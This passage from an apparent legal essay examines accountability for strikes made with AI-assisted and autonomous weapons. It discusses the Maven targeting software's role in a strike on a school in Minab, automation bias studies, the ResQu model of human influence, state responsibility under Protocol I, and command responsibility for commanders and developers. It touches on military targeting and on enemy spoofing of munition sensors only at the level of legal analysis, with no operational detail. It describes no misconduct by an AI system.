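The causes of the mistake are still in dispute. Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the results as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role, since overreliance on AI was only one of the four causes listed. The intelligence and imagery could have misled human analysts too, and officials chose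 to cut staff in the office responsible for protecting civilians.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the US targeting software, had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir, which makes the software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both statements could be true, because software that works as designed will still recommend a school if its database lists the building as part of a naval base.

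David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that a human had probably made the final decision. If this informed opinion is right, Maven was a decision-support system and the Tomahawk was not an autonomous weapon. But the reports do not establish what that person checked, or how long the check took. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average suggests how hard it would have been to re-examine every target on the day, but it does not measure the time anyone spent on the school, because many people work in parallel and may have prepared targets months earlier.

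The planners were targeting a stationary building, whereas the Vincennes and Patriot crews faced aircraft that were moving towards them. If the reports of outdated data are correct, the best time to find the mistake was before the war. Orders for such a system should therefore require someone to recheck any evidence older than a set limit before the target is attacked. Analysts need training in tracing a recommendation to its sources, since three matching entries may all derive from one old map. Supervisors should track how many targets each reviewer approves and rejects, and slow the operation down if reviewers cannot keep up.

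Outsiders cannot yet tell who, if anyone, will be held to account. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, the Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted the results. Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. The UN investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

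### Automation bias

Hawley attributes the Patriot crews' behaviour partly to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. This bias can lead people to miss a problem the machine has not pointed out, or to follow a wrong recommendation even when better evidence is available.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. The gauges were always right, while the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time. Students without an aid responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases.

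The experiment isolates a problem that is hard to prove from an accident report, although its subjects were students in a laboratory rather than trained crews in combat. The students had correct information on the screen and enough time to read it, but having the aid made them less likely to use that information. A state therefore cannot show that its operators supervise a weapon merely by showing that they had the right data.

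In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how experience with AI affects reliance on it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not carry over to soldiers, but they give armies a reason to test whether a short introductory course on a new weapon makes its operators too trusting.

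### How much does the operator add?

Automation bias concerns mistakes, but an operator may contribute little even when everything goes well. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to measure that contribution. Their model takes the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the automated part's information and output are known, and divides it by the total uncertainty about the action. A result of 0% means the machine's behaviour fully predicts the action, and 100% means it doesn't help predict the action at all.

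For example, suppose software recommends firing at half of all tracks, and the operator follows its recommendation, whether to fire or to hold, 99% of the time. Before anyone knows the recommendation, the uncertainty about the action is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing the recommendation reduces this to about 0.08 bits, so the operator's share is about 8%. If the operator departs from the recommendation 10% of the time, the share rises to about 47%.

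Douer and Meyer conclude from their analysis of autonomous weapons that people often have little influence on the outcome, even when they formally have major functions. They therefore consider it misleading to promise a "human in the loop" without examining what that person can change. They also warn that the law may hold an operator fully responsible for an outcome the operator barely influenced.

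A higher share is not necessarily better. An operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100%. On the Vincennes, the crew added much to what the sensors had recorded, and the most important part was false. A low share may mean that the machine is very good and the operator rightly agrees with it. The model measures influence, not the quality of judgement or legal liability. It fits combat poorly because it assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of how the person and machine perform, and leaves out time pressure.

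In a later paper, *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021), Douer and Meyer compared the model with behaviour in two laboratory experiments. Participants classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the influence people actually had and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system. This is the opposite of automation bias, so armies cannot assume that all operators who err will rely on a system too much.

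A more useful test of supervision would record when operators disagree with the machine and whether they are right. Trainers could insert false alarms and missed threats into exercises without warning. If operators accepted 65 of 100 wrong recommendations to attack, they would have stopped only 35 wrong attacks. Trainers would also have to count how often operators rejected correct recommendations, since a crew that refused everything would stop all 100 wrong attacks but be useless in defence. A government could then set a minimum standard for both kinds of error and bar crews who fall below it from operating the weapon until they have trained further.

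## Is the state responsible for an unlawful strike it did not intend?

The crews who shot down the airliner in 1988 and the Tornado in 2003 did not mean to kill the people they killed. A commander whose munition selects the wrong vehicle does not intend that strike either. Intent matters greatly when a court tries a person for a war crime, but much less in a claim against a state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for such a claim in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, which lawyers widely regard as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The Articles set no general requirement of intent or negligence, so a claimant has to prove a state of mind only if the obligation itself includes one.

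### Whose act is the strike?

Attribution is usually simple when a state's own forces use the weapon. Under Article 4 of the 2001 Articles, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's conduct, and an army is a state organ. Under Article 7, this holds even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it acts in its official capacity. A strike is therefore still attributed to the state even if the lieutenant who launched the munition ignored the approved search area.

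Article 91 of Protocol I makes a party to the conflict responsible for "all acts" of members of its armed forces, which may go further than Article 7. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) cites the jurist Frits Kalshoven, who thought that Article 91 covers even what soldiers do as private individuals, because in war it is often unclear whether they are acting privately or as soldiers. On that view, the state would be responsible if a soldier used the unit's drone to attack someone over a private quarrel.

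The International Court of Justice applied these rules in *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), a case about abuses by Ugandan troops in eastern Congo. It attributed the conduct of the whole army and of individual soldiers to Uganda, whether or not the soldiers had disobeyed instructions. It also described the rule in Article 91 as customary, so it binds states that have not joined the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel.

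Article 91 covers only the armed forces of a party to a conflict. This matters for Article 80 because a civilian procurement office may make the decisive mistake in peacetime. The claimant can then rely on Article 4, which covers every organ of the state at all times.

### The objection that a weapon is not a person

Article 91 refers to acts committed by "persons", and according to the Commission's commentary, a state acts only through what people do or fail to do. If a munition selected the wrong vehicle by itself, a government might argue that nobody in its army committed the act.

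According to Gaeta's summary of *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin sees no difficulty in holding the state responsible if an operator can override the weapon or if the software only advises, because political and military leaders chose the system and set its limits. But if nobody can intervene after launch, Boutin considers the link between human conduct and the violation too weak. Boutin therefore proposes treating the weapon as if it acted under the state's direction and control, the test in Article 8 for people outside the state's organs.

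Gaeta has two replies. First, if the leaders' decision to use a system is a sufficient link when an operator has a nominal veto, it is hard to see why it should not be sufficient without one. The second, more fundamental reply is that attribution does not depend on causation. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Commission's rules, described attribution as a legal operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. A state has no body, so it can act only through people whose conduct in its service the law treats as the state's own. The soldiers who launch a munition carry out the attack, whatever means they use, and the law attributes that attack to the state.

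Pacholska (2022) reaches the same result in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, but defines the wrongful conduct more narrowly, as the commander's decision to use a weapon without being able to foresee that it would engage only lawful targets. Gaeta and Pacholska both answer the objection, but their explanations differ in what a claimant has to prove next. If the state's act is the whole attack, including the munition's dive on a vehicle, the claimant can ask whether that vehicle was a lawful target. If the act is only the decision to launch, the claimant has to show that the decision was wrong given what people knew at the time.

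Pacholska also considers weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation, which do not yet exist, and suggests that the law could one day treat them as agents of the state, because it seems unfair to make the state's responsibility depend on the wrongdoing of a commander who used a properly reviewed weapon as intended. This change would remove any remaining doubt about the word "persons". The unfairness is smaller than it looks, though, because a state can owe compensation for a soldier's act without disciplining the soldier.

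### Contractors and armed groups

Article 5 attributes a private body's conduct to the state if the state's law empowers that body to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity. This could cover a company whose employees operate armed drones for a defence ministry. A company that only writes the software probably does not exercise such authority. The software company's status seldom matters for the strike itself, because the state's own soldiers launch the weapon and the attack is theirs even if the company wrote the faulty code.

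An armed group's attacks are harder to attribute to a state. Under Article 8, the group must act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice required effective control of the operation in which the violations occurred. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that financing, organising and equipping the group, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole were not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control", which is easier to prove.

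In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane (2026) prefers the overall control test for AI weapons, partly because opaque software makes it hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. However, Article 8 concerns the state's control over the group, not the group's control over its weapon, so opaque software is a weak reason to change the test. The International Court of Justice also declined to adopt overall control for attribution in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), its main judgment on the Srebrenica genocide. In the Congo case, it did not attribute one rebel movement's conduct to Uganda, although Uganda had trained the movement and given it military support.

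A state may, however, give a weapon to an armed group and keep running part of it. If the state's technicians write the target profiles, send the updates or activate munitions remotely, they are acting for the state under Article 4. The claimant can then base a case on their conduct even if the group's own conduct is not attributable to the state.

A state that arms another state may also be responsible under Article 16 for assisting that state's violations. According to Zigane, the supplier must know the circumstances that make the other state's conduct wrongful, give the aid in order to facilitate that conduct, and be bound by the same obligation. An ordinary sale of munitions that the buyer later misuses would not normally meet these conditions.

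### Does the law forgive a reasonable mistake?

A claimant who proves that the strike was the state's act must still show that it broke a rule. The rules on precautions and proportionality depend on what was feasible and expected at the time, but lawyers disagree about whether an attack on civilians violates the rule of distinction if the attacker reasonably mistook them for combatants.

To examine this problem, Pacholska imagines an army base whose automated defences can fire at people. The system picks out anyone who carries a weapon, comes within a set distance and shows signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an attack approach the base through the fields. They carry machetes for protection and do not respond to the warning lights and sirens. In one version, sentries look at the group and confirm that it seems hostile, and the commander authorises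 fire. In the other, the system fires by itself. Pacholska finds no violation when the sentries have checked, assuming no other precaution was feasible, but does find one when the system fires by itself, because people could have checked the targets and did not.

The case for forgiving such mistakes starts from the word "directing", because directing an attack at civilians arguably implies some intention to hit them. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies to have ruled on state responsibility for violations in battle, rejected a claim over destroyed civilian property because it saw no evidence that Eritrea had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London described distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians". Under New Zealand's military manual, a commander's decision is not unlawful if a place the commander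 honestly believed to be a military target turns out to be civilian. Pacholska finds similar statements by Israel and the United States, and no clear practice to the contrary.

The opposing argument, that a state can violate the rules on distinction without intent, rests on the Protocol's wording. The basic rules on distinction do not mention a state of mind, whereas Article 85 makes an attack on civilians a grave breach only if the person acts "wilfully". If the basic rules already required intent, the drafters would hardly have needed to add that word. Gaeta agrees, concluding that an honest and reasonable mistake still violates many of the rules on attack, including the prohibition on attacking civilians.

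The rulings support excusing mistakes less than they first seem to. Artillery can lawfully damage civilian property near a military target, and the Claims Commission found no proof that the Eritrean shelling went beyond that. It therefore did not have to decide whether a state is responsible when a gunner aims at a house he has mistaken for a barracks. The London court was hearing a dispute about arms exports to Saudi Arabia and mentioned the rule only in passing. The remaining support comes from statements by a few governments, which conflict with a fairly clear text. Because the question is unsettled, a claimant is safer arguing that the attackers failed to take a feasible precaution, which neither side excuses.

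In 2015, a US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42 staff and patients of Médecins Sans Frontières. The general in command told the Senate that US forces had struck the hospital by mistake. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) reports that the military disciplined sixteen people but found no war crime. Pacholska cites the military's own report to show that if attackers fail to take feasible precautions, an unintended attack is commonly considered a violation of the rules on both precautions and distinction.

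### Mistakes that nobody makes

Both sides of this debate have in mind a person who misjudges a target. When a Harpy dives on an airport's radar, nobody has misjudged that radar, because nobody had any belief about it. The commander believed only that the munition would pick out military radars. If the law excuses anything here, it must be reasonable reliance on the weapon. Whether reliance was reasonable depends on the tests, the settings and the reports of earlier strikes. The state holds most of this information, and it should not be able to make a commander's ignorance reasonable by failing to pass the information on.

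The hardest case for a claimant is a pure malfunction, such as when a fin breaks in flight and a well-maintained munition falls on a house. Pacholska notes that lawyers traditionally do not consider harm from a technical error a breach, and usually treat a simple mechanical failure as force majeure. Under Article 23 of the 2001 Articles, force majeure excuses a state when an event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply.

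Gaeta doubts that errors by autonomous weapons could easily meet the strict conditions for force majeure. A state cannot plead force majeure if it caused the situation or assumed the risk of it, and an army that fields a weapon with a measured error rate has arguably assumed the risk of those errors. But a state needs force majeure only if there is a breach to excuse, so a government can do without it if it persuades a court that reasonable reliance on the weapon does not breach the rules on attacks.

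Pacholska also warns against treating every failure of military AI as a "technical error". In Yemen, the Saudi-led coalition's investigators often gave this explanation for civilian deaths, but the coalition's procedures did not appear to change. This pattern led UN experts to question the coalition's commitment to the law. A series of technical errors suggests that nobody is correcting the cause, even though any single error may be bad luck.

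### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued instead in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that autonomous weapons create a need for "war torts", for which states would be responsible. An autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and prosecutors would then have nobody to charge. Crootof saw a precedent in tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injuries and grew in response to the accidents of the Industrial Revolution.

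The 2016 article defined war torts as serious violations of humanitarian law, so that definition does not help a claimant who cannot prove a violation. In a second article, *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposed that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war. A victim would have to prove the harm and who caused it, but not that anyone had broken a rule.

Space law offers a precedent by making states liable, without proof of fault, for damage their space objects cause on the ground. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

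Governments accepted that rule when they expected few accidents. They are much less likely to accept liability for every civilian their forces lawfully harm. A rich state might also treat the payments as a cost of fighting, and a poor one might be unable to pay. If victims received the same sum whether or not the attack was lawful, a finding of illegality could matter less. A scheme could reduce this problem by adding further consequences for unlawful attacks.

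Limiting the scheme to autonomous weapons would also let an army avoid liability by choosing a less accurate weapon that a person aims, even if it expected that weapon to kill more civilians. Crootof's 2022 proposal avoids this by covering all weapons, but that makes it far more expensive and so harder for governments to accept. Other lawyers see less need for new rules. Ford argues in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* that the existing law of armed conflict is sufficient for most types of autonomous weapon.

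Nayak and colleagues have drafted a narrower treaty clause for autonomous cyber weapons. A state would be responsible for harm that such a weapon causes within the limits set at deployment, whether or not a person approved the target. The state could avoid responsibility only by proving that its human control of the weapon scored above a set threshold and that the harm came from an action outside the programmed limits. The clause sensibly places the burden of proof on the state, which has the records. But the exception would cover some of the malfunctions for which existing law already leaves victims without compensation.

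### Can a state breach Article 80 without an unlawful strike?

A claimant who cannot prove a violation of the attack rules may still be able to show that the state failed to instruct or supervise its forces. This requires evidence of what the army ordered, tested and checked, but not a reconstruction of what the munition detected in its last seconds.

On the reading of Article 80 set out earlier, a state that fields a munition without any orders on its use is in breach before anyone is hurt. In a comparable example from the Commission's commentary, a state that has promised in a treaty to enact a uniform law breaks its promise by not enacting it, and other parties need not show that they suffered damage. Article 86 of Protocol I also recognises breaches that "result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so". Boutin argues that a state can be responsible before deployment if, while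 developing or buying a system, it fails to ensure that the system complies with the law.

*Bosnia v. Serbia* provides the best argument against this reading. The Court did not attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Serbia, but held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent it under the Genocide Convention. This duty of due diligence was an obligation of conduct, which required Serbia to use all means reasonably available to it. A state breaches the duty if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped prevent genocide. But the Court added that a breach occurs only if genocide takes place. Article 14 of the 2001 Articles sets a similar rule for obligations to prevent a given event. A government could therefore argue that poor supervision breaches Article 80 only when an unlawful strike follows.

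The argument does not fit the wording of Article 80 well. The article requires states to take certain steps, not to prevent a particular event, and a state can fail to take them even if luck prevents any harm. The Court also made clear that it was not setting a general rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent. The argument is strongest for paragraph 1, because a government may claim that a measure cannot have been "necessary" if no violation followed without it. But a state has to decide in advance what is necessary, so a measure can be necessary even if no violation follows when it is left out.

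### How much effort is enough?

In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court held that the effort a state owes depends on its capacity to influence the people concerned, including its distance from the events and the strength of its links with those people. Serbia had considerable influence over the Bosnian Serb forces but did not command them. A government commands its own army, so a court should expect more of it under Article 80. Requiring a manifest failure before holding a state responsible also seems too lenient when the state can order its troops to stop using a signal library.

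Serbia's duty to act began when it learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. A state has to start supervising an autonomous weapon before it has any such warning, because supervision is how it would discover the risk. The analogy works better once reports suggest that a munition is attacking the wrong objects, since the state then knows of a serious risk and has to investigate.

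The Court also ruled out the defence that prevention would have failed anyway. To establish a breach, it is enough that the measures the state failed to take might have helped. Likewise, a government that ignored warnings about its weapon should not be able to escape Article 80 by arguing that its engineers would never have found the fault.

*Congo v. Uganda* is a closer analogy in one respect, because it involved a state's own troops. The Court held that Uganda had violated a duty of vigilance by failing to take adequate measures to stop its soldiers from looting Congo's natural resources. Uganda had pointed to a radio message from its president that forbade soldiers to do business there, but the Court evidently considered an unenforced order insufficient. The Court did not base this finding on Article 80, however. Its list of the Protocol I articles that Uganda had violated includes Article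 57 but not Article 80.

A breach of Article 80 may be easier to prove than an unlawful attack, but it may also bring victims less money. If nobody has suffered harm, the state has to end the breach and, where appropriate, give assurances that it will not repeat it. Compensation requires a link between the breach and an injury. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court awarded no compensation for the failure to prevent genocide, because Bosnia had not shown with sufficient certainty that proper efforts would have averted it. In its 2022 judgment on compensation in the Congo case, by contrast, the Court required Uganda to show that its lack of vigilance had not caused a particular injury in Ituri, a district it had occupied. If courts applied the same approach to autonomous weapons, a state would have to show that proper supervision would not have prevented the strike. However, the Court based that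 approach on Uganda's special duties as an occupier.

### An ambulance, four times

Suppose a brigade launches a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, against enemy supply trucks. The munition's target profile describes the shape, heat and speed of a military truck. The munition dives on an ambulance and kills three people. Both sides have joined Protocol I. The ambulance is specially protected as a medical vehicle, and Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not specially protected. The brigade is part of its state's army, so the attack is attributable to that state under Articles 4 and 91 in every version below, except possibly when the enemy interferes.

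In the simplest version, the brigade's own map shows a hospital inside the search area, and the planners excluded neither the hospital nor the road to it. The state has very probably breached the attack rules, because the planners should have expected ambulances on that road and could easily have moved the boundary. Even a lawyer who excuses reasonable mistakes would not excuse this one. Whether the state also breached Article 80 depends on its orders. If headquarters never told its units to exclude hospitals, it failed to instruct them. If it did tell them and the brigade disobeyed, the state is still responsible for the strike but may have complied with Article 80, provided someone was checking how units drew their search areas. The government's best argument would be that excluding the road was not feasible, for instance because the enemy's trucks also used it, and that tests had shown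 that the munition reliably rejected ambulances.

The claim is much weaker if there was no hospital nearby and the munition erred no more often than it had in tests. Suppose realistic tests produced one wrong strike in 200 attacks. An army that carries out 600 attacks should expect about three mistakes, but it can't know where they will happen. On Gaeta's view, the strike violates distinction because the munition attacked a protected vehicle. On Pacholska's view, it probably does not if the decision to launch was reasonable and no better precaution was feasible. The law is also unsettled on whether planners must count expected misidentifications when they assess proportionality, since lawyers usually apply that rule to bystanders near a lawful target.

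The state probably did not breach Article 80 in this version if it gave proper orders and kept checking the results. But one strike cannot show whether the weapon is performing as it did in the tests. If three of the first 100 attacks hit the wrong vehicle, supervisors should be worried, because a munition with an error rate of one in 200 would make three or more errors in 100 attacks only about 1.4% of the time. If the state complied with both sets of rules, the victims may have no legal right to compensation. Crootof's 2022 proposal would make the greatest difference to these victims.

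Now suppose the manufacturer changed how the munition recognises trucks, and nobody tested the update. Two units then reported attacks on civilian vans, and headquarters ignored the reports. The brigade's commander knew none of this. The government would argue that the commander acted reasonably on the information available. The claimant would reply that the duty of constant care binds the party to the conflict as a whole, and that headquarters had the information. The claimant has the better argument, although no court has decided how far courts may combine what different parts of an army knew about an autonomous weapon.

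The breach of Article 80 is much clearer here because the state skipped a necessary test and did not act on what its supervision had revealed. Hathaway and Khan studied the US military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. In proposals for reform to which Khan did not contribute, Hathaway similarly wants more emphasis on states' legal obligation to correct systems that produce repeated, avoidable mistakes. Hathaway and Khan do not analyse AI systems, but they ask whether the same obligation would apply to AI systems. Under Article 80 it should, and the breach began before the munition hit the ambulance. To obtain compensation, the claimant would still have to link the failure to the deaths, perhaps by testing the update afterwards and showing that it regularly mistakes ambulances for trucks.

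In the last version, the enemy feeds false signals to the munition's sensors. The brigade is still the attacker, and attribution does not change. If the enemy instead takes control of the munition and steers it into the ambulance, the strike is better understood as the enemy's own attack, and the launching state might answer only for failing to secure its weapon.

Decoys and misinformation are lawful ruses under Article 37 of the Protocol. But a force that deliberately makes an ambulance look like a military truck violates its own duty to protect the people inside, so both states may be responsible. Under Article 51, one side's violations do not release the other from its duty to take precautions. The brigade may have a good defence if the trick was new and the brigade's commander could not reasonably have expected it. The defence fails if the enemy had been using the trick for weeks and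 the brigade could have changed the settings or used another weapon.

Article 80 raises much the same question for headquarters. Armies expect deception in war, so the state should have tested the munition against known tricks and told its units when not to rely on the sensors. When it discovers a new trick, it has to warn them without delay. The parties would probably argue most about the facts, because a government has a reason to blame the enemy for a fault in its own software. The government would need a record of the signals the munition received before it dived to make that explanation convincing.

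## Can a commander, operator or developer be convicted?

A prosecutor cannot charge anyone with breaching Article 80, because the article binds states and other parties to a conflict but defines no offence and sets no punishment. Courts cannot read it as a criminal rule either, because Article 75 bars a party to the conflict from convicting people for conduct that was not an offence at the time. A criminal case has to rest on other provisions. The closest are Article 86, on failures to act, and Article 87, on commanders.

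### From the ministry to the commander

Article 87 obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Commanders must also ensure, as far as their level of responsibility requires, that their troops know the law. A commander who learns that subordinates are about to violate it must take steps to stop them, and may have to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings afterwards. The ICRC applies the term "commander" to everyone from strategic leaders to junior leaders with only a few subordinates, which would include a corporal in charge of a small drone team.

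If a ministry's orders under Article 80 require a report after every activation, the commander must make sure operators write the reports and must act on any worrying ones. But Article 87 is still addressed to governments, which must impose these duties through their own laws and regulations.

Article 86 comes closer to criminal law. Under it, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors from "penal or disciplinary responsibility, as the case may be". Superiors are answerable if they did not take all feasible measures within their power and either knew of the breach or had information that should have led them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. The phrase "as the case may be" allows for failures that deserve a reprimand but not prison.

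The ICRC's legal fact sheet *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* points out that the treaties do not expressly class a superior's failure to act as a grave breach. The duty to prosecute or extradite suspects, wherever the crime took place, applies only to grave breaches, so states need to make the failure punishable in their own law.

### Who carries out the attack?

The simplest charge is that the person who launched the weapon attacked civilians. The defence might reply that the weapon chose the target. Gaeta argues that the user who launches the munition carries out the attack even if the munition malfunctions, just as with a conventional missile that misses its intended target. Gaeta rejects the theory, held by a few theorists, that a machine can perform a criminal act. One of them counts any movement of a robot's arm as such an act, even under remote control.

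Gaeta draws a comparison with a Californian case in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people. The driver was later convicted. His or her fault was fairly easy to identify because Tesla tells its drivers to stay alert. But a commander who lawfully launches a munition that nobody can recall has no comparable duty to watch it, so the prosecutor has to find the fault earlier, in the decision to launch.

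That decision must also fit the definition of a crime. A wilful attack on civilians is a grave breach under Article 85 of the Protocol only if it causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, whether or not anyone is hurt. If someone launches a munition at a bus full of civilians and the munition fails to explode, the ICC could in principle try that person, although the attack would not be a grave breach.

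Poor planning meets neither definition. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) notes that neglecting the precautions in attack is not a crime under international law, though the state may be responsible for it. An officer who forgets to check a list of hospitals may have violated Article 57, and the army can discipline that officer, but a war crimes prosecutor has to prove a guiltier state of mind than carelessness.

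### Is it enough to accept a risk?

A commander who loads a target profile of school buses plainly intends to attack civilians. The harder case is recklessness, the legal term for when a defendant knows that the munition may well hit civilians, hopes that it won't, and launches it anyway.

Recklessness may be enough under Protocol I. In the ICRC's 1987 commentary, as quoted on the website Crimes of War, "wilfully" includes someone who "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view in its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. According to Gaeta, the tribunal seems to have required intent for the act of attacking, but only recklessness about whether the people attacked were civilians. The tribunal wrote that the attacker "should have been aware"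 of their status, which, taken literally, would go further than the commentary and also cover honest carelessness.

The ICC's rules are stricter. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision says otherwise. Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's appeals judges have read "will occur in the ordinary course of events" to mean virtual certainty. The Elements of Crimes, which the court's member states adopted to guide its judges, also require that the attacker intended civilians to be the object of the attack.

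Gaeta concludes that the ICC can punish an indiscriminate attack by someone who did not intend to hit civilians only if the expected civilian harm was excessive. This separate crime requires knowledge that the harm would be excessive, and the court's statute lists it only for international conflicts. Marta Bo, another specialist whom Gaeta discusses, says the court must either interpret "intentionally" to cover at least the most serious risk-taking or leave most indiscriminate attacks unpunished under the statute.

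The second result is unattractive, but it fits the text better. It would be odd for the word "intentionally" to lower the standard that Article 30 sets, and Article 22 requires judges to resolve ambiguity in the definition of a crime in the defendant's favour. A prosecutor whose evidence shows only recklessness would have a better chance in a national court that applies the Protocol's grave breach provisions.

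UN investigators found recklessness and an indiscriminate attack in the school strike in Minab. On Gaeta's reading, those findings would not by themselves secure a conviction under the Rome Statute, because the prosecutor would have to show that the attackers intended to hit civilians or knew that the civilian harm would be excessive. A prosecutor examining a strike by an autonomous weapon may not even find a decision like the one at Minab, where somebody approved a particular building.

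Error rates make "virtual certainty" harder to apply. Suppose a munition hits a protected vehicle in one attack out of 200. An operator who launches one munition can be 99.5% confident that it will not hit a protected vehicle. A general who approves 600 such attacks faces a 95% chance of at least one mistake, and with 2,000 attacks the chance exceeds 99.99%. The general is then virtually certain that some protected vehicle will be hit, although no operator is. A court would probably not convict on that basis, because it would then have to convict anyone who orders a long artillery campaign, since some shells always go astray. The case against the general would be much stronger if staff had reported that the mistakes were happening on one road and the general kept sending munitions there.

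### Is the weapon a subordinate?

A prosecutor who cannot prove that a senior officer took part in a crime can instead rely on command responsibility, which makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. The ICRC regards the rule as customary law in both international and civil wars. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires that the superior had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

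Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, ask whether a commander could be liable in this way for the weapon's own conduct. They mean software that finds and attacks targets in enemy networks, such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges and could not communicate with its operators once inside the facility. In their view, a commander's link to such a weapon "resembles and replicates" the link to soldiers, because the weapon and soldiers both operate within a system of command and control. The commander can order, restrict, monitor and withdraw the weapon. The ICC's trial judges treated similar powers over troops as signs of effective control in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader.

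Spadaro answers that the power to restrict, replace and withdraw a weapon does not make it a subordinate, since commanders have that power over every weapon, including a howitzer. The Bemba judges also considered the power to promote and discipline people, which cannot apply to software. Effective control is the ability to prevent crimes, punish them or refer them to the authorities. Nobody can punish or try a munition, so the commander could never perform part of the superior's duty. Buchan and Tsagourias partly answer this by arguing that the judges defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining or holding back. A commander can do that by repairing the software or taking the weapon out of service.

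Buchan and Tsagourias also disagree with Spadaro about whether there is a crime for the commander to answer for. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that software could meet the mental requirement in Article 30 of the Rome Statute, since it can register facts and predict the effects of an attack. But they prefer to argue that a subordinate's forbidden act is enough, even without a guilty mind. For example, a commander who lets a soldier with a severe mental illness kill civilians can be liable even though the soldier is not. Spadaro sees that as an exception for unusual people, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. Spadaro therefore insists that a human subordinate must have committed, or been about to commit, a crime with all its elements.

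Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that the doctrine can apply to autonomous cyber weapons "with the necessary adjustments and interpretative refinement", but that it faces "serious challenges" as weapons approach the highest levels of autonomy.

The treaties better support Spadaro's view. Article 87 refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control, and a munition is neither. Article 86 refers to a subordinate's "breach" rather than a crime, which gives some support to Buchan and Tsagourias, but only someone bound by a rule can breach it.

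A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it will attack civilians can already be charged with the attack itself. Treating the weapon as a subordinate would mainly relax the mental element, extending liability to commanders who did not know but should have known. Carelessness with an autonomous weapon would then be a war crime, even though the same carelessness with artillery is not. Concern about civilians does not justify that difference.

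### What the superior knew, did and caused

If there is a human subordinate, the court next considers what the superior knew. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether the superior had information that gave notice of the crimes, which is close to the wording of Article 86. Under the ICC's "should have known" test, commanders must also seek out information, according to the judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba. The test is more lenient for civilian superiors, such as the head of a procurement office, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

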